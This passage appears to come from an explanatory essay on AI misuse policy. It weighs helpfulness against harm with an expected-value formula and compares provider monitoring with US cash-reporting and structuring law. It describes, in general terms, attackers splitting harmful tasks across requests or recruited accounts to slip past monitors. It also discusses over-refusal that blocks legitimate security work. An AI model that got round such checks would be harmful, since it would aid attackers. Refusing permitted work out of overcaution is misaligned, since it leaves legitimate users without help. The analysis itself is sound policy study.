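A simple formula captures the idea. Let *q* be the share of senders who intend harm, *B* the benefit of a helpful reply to an innocent sender, and *H* the extra harm that a malicious sender can do with it. Information that is already a web search away adds little to *H*. The average value of helping is

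(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*,

so helping is better than refusing when *H*/*B* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q*. The table uses invented numbers, with *B* set at 1:

| Request | Malicious senders per 1,000 | *H* | Net value of 1,000 helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix? | 10 | 5 | 990 − 50 = +940 |
| Ideas for a petty but harmless revenge | 600 | 0.2 | 400 − 120 = +280 |
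| Working code to break into a server | 10 | 500 | 990 − 5,000 = −4,010 |
| Production steps for a nerve agent | 1 | 1,000,000 | 999 − 1,000,000 = −999,001 |

Claude should help with the petty revenge request even though most people who send it mean harm, and refuse the nerve agent request even though 999 in 1,000 senders mean no harm. Anthropic accepts both conclusions in general terms. It writes that some tasks may be too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million could misuse them. Refusing at those odds requires *H* to be about a million times *B* in the formula, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

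Verified access works partly by changing *q*. Suppose an identity check turns away 95% of the malicious senders in the third row and 10% of the innocent ones. The proportion of malicious senders falls from 10 in 1,000 to about one in 1,800 among those who pass. The net value of 1,000 replies rises to about +720, so a provider can reasonably give verified users an answer that it refuses to everyone else.

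Anthropic adds that thinking in policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. One way is to look for a piece that few innocent people need. Suppose an attack takes five pieces, and the number of innocent people who want each piece, per attacker, is 10,000, 8,000, 5,000, 2,000 and 50. If the attacker can't get the last piece elsewhere, refusing it stops the attack and affects only 50 innocent people. Refusing all five would affect up to 25,050. But if 10,000 innocent people wanted each piece, refusing even one would affect 10,000 people, and only a very serious harm would justify that.

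This approach needs no memory or identity checks, and it treats people who send the same message in the same context alike, but it guarantees little else. Nobody knows *q* or *H* precisely, and in the third row, helping would be right if one in 1,000 senders were malicious instead of ten. Senders also adapt, so if Claude helps anyone who claims to be a nurse, people with bad intentions will start making that claim. Anthropic doesn't rely on this reasoning alone. It also tells Claude that it needn't be the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude have their own safeguards.

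### Making the local rule stricter

A company that adds no information to the exchange can still enforce some global rules by using stricter local ones. For the $1,000 daily limit, it could cap each transfer. If the agent can pay only at four fixed times a day, a $250 cap guarantees the limit but also blocks a single $900 transfer, which the original rule permits. If the agent can pay as often as it likes, enough small transfers will exceed the limit under any cap, so the only safe local rule is to forbid transfers altogether.

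Split tasks create a similar problem. Suppose an attack takes five requests, each identical to an innocent one, and a monitor refuses a share *p* of such requests at random. It refuses at least one of the five with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

To reach 90%, *p* must be about 37%, so the monitor would also refuse more than a third of the innocent requests. An attacker who can repeat a refused request would still get through eventually.

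Strict rules already hinder security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have faced high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Such a refusal can cause harm if it delays a repair and an attacker finds the weakness first. Anthropic likewise warns Claude against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

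A stricter rule makes the most sense when the harm is severe and few innocent people need what it forbids. A ban on production steps for nerve agents would inconvenience very few chemists, but a ban on network-scanning code would affect much of the security industry, and an attacker could find a scanner elsewhere.

### The precedent of cash reporting

US banking law combines a local rule, a counter and a ban on evasion. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. This local rule alone would be easy to avoid, because someone with $12,000 could deposit $6,000 twice. The regulations therefore require a bank to add up the deposits it knows are by or for the same person, and to report them as one transaction if they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The same goes for withdrawals.

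Someone can still avoid a report based on daily totals by spreading transactions over several days. The law therefore makes it a separate crime, called structuring, to split transactions in order to avoid the report.

| Cash deposits | Must the bank report the total? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 on Monday | Yes | No |
| $6,000 at each of two branches on Monday, to avoid a report | Yes, if the bank knows they belong together | Yes |
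| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, to avoid a report | No | Yes |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, because a shop took that much each day | No | No |

The deposits in the last two rows are identical, so no counter can tell them apart. The ban on structuring requires a global judgement about purpose, which the threshold and the daily total avoid. It also produces false alarms. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the tax authority had enforced the structuring laws mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. Congress restricted seizures under these laws in 2019.

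The $10,000 threshold can be crude because crossing it has mild consequences. The bank files a form, and the customer still makes the deposit. An AI provider could send an exchange for review instead of refusing it, but somebody would have to store and read it.

The law depends above all on reliable identification. For a reportable transaction, a bank must verify who is at the counter and record the taxpayer number of the person the money is for. It can use those details to add up a person's deposits across branches. Opening an AI account may take little more than an e-mail address. Totalling each account's use separately would have revealed little about the proxy network that resold access to Claude. Programmes such as Daybreak put a provider in a position more like a bank's, but only for the customers who join.

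Cash is also easier to add up. Every dollar counts the same, whereas nobody can say how many harmless coding questions amount to a cyberattack. And all US banks report to the same agency, which can notice a person who uses a different bank each day. AI companies sometimes share evidence about attackers, but they have no comparable system for combining their records.

Banks can miss a group of people working together even when they have verified each person's identity. Money launderers recruit several people with genuine documents to deposit a few thousand dollars each, which investigators call smurfing. The law counts these deposits together because they serve one person, but a bank can do so only if it knows about the arrangement. An AI provider faces the same difficulty when an attacker recruits five verified security professionals and gives each of them one piece of the work.
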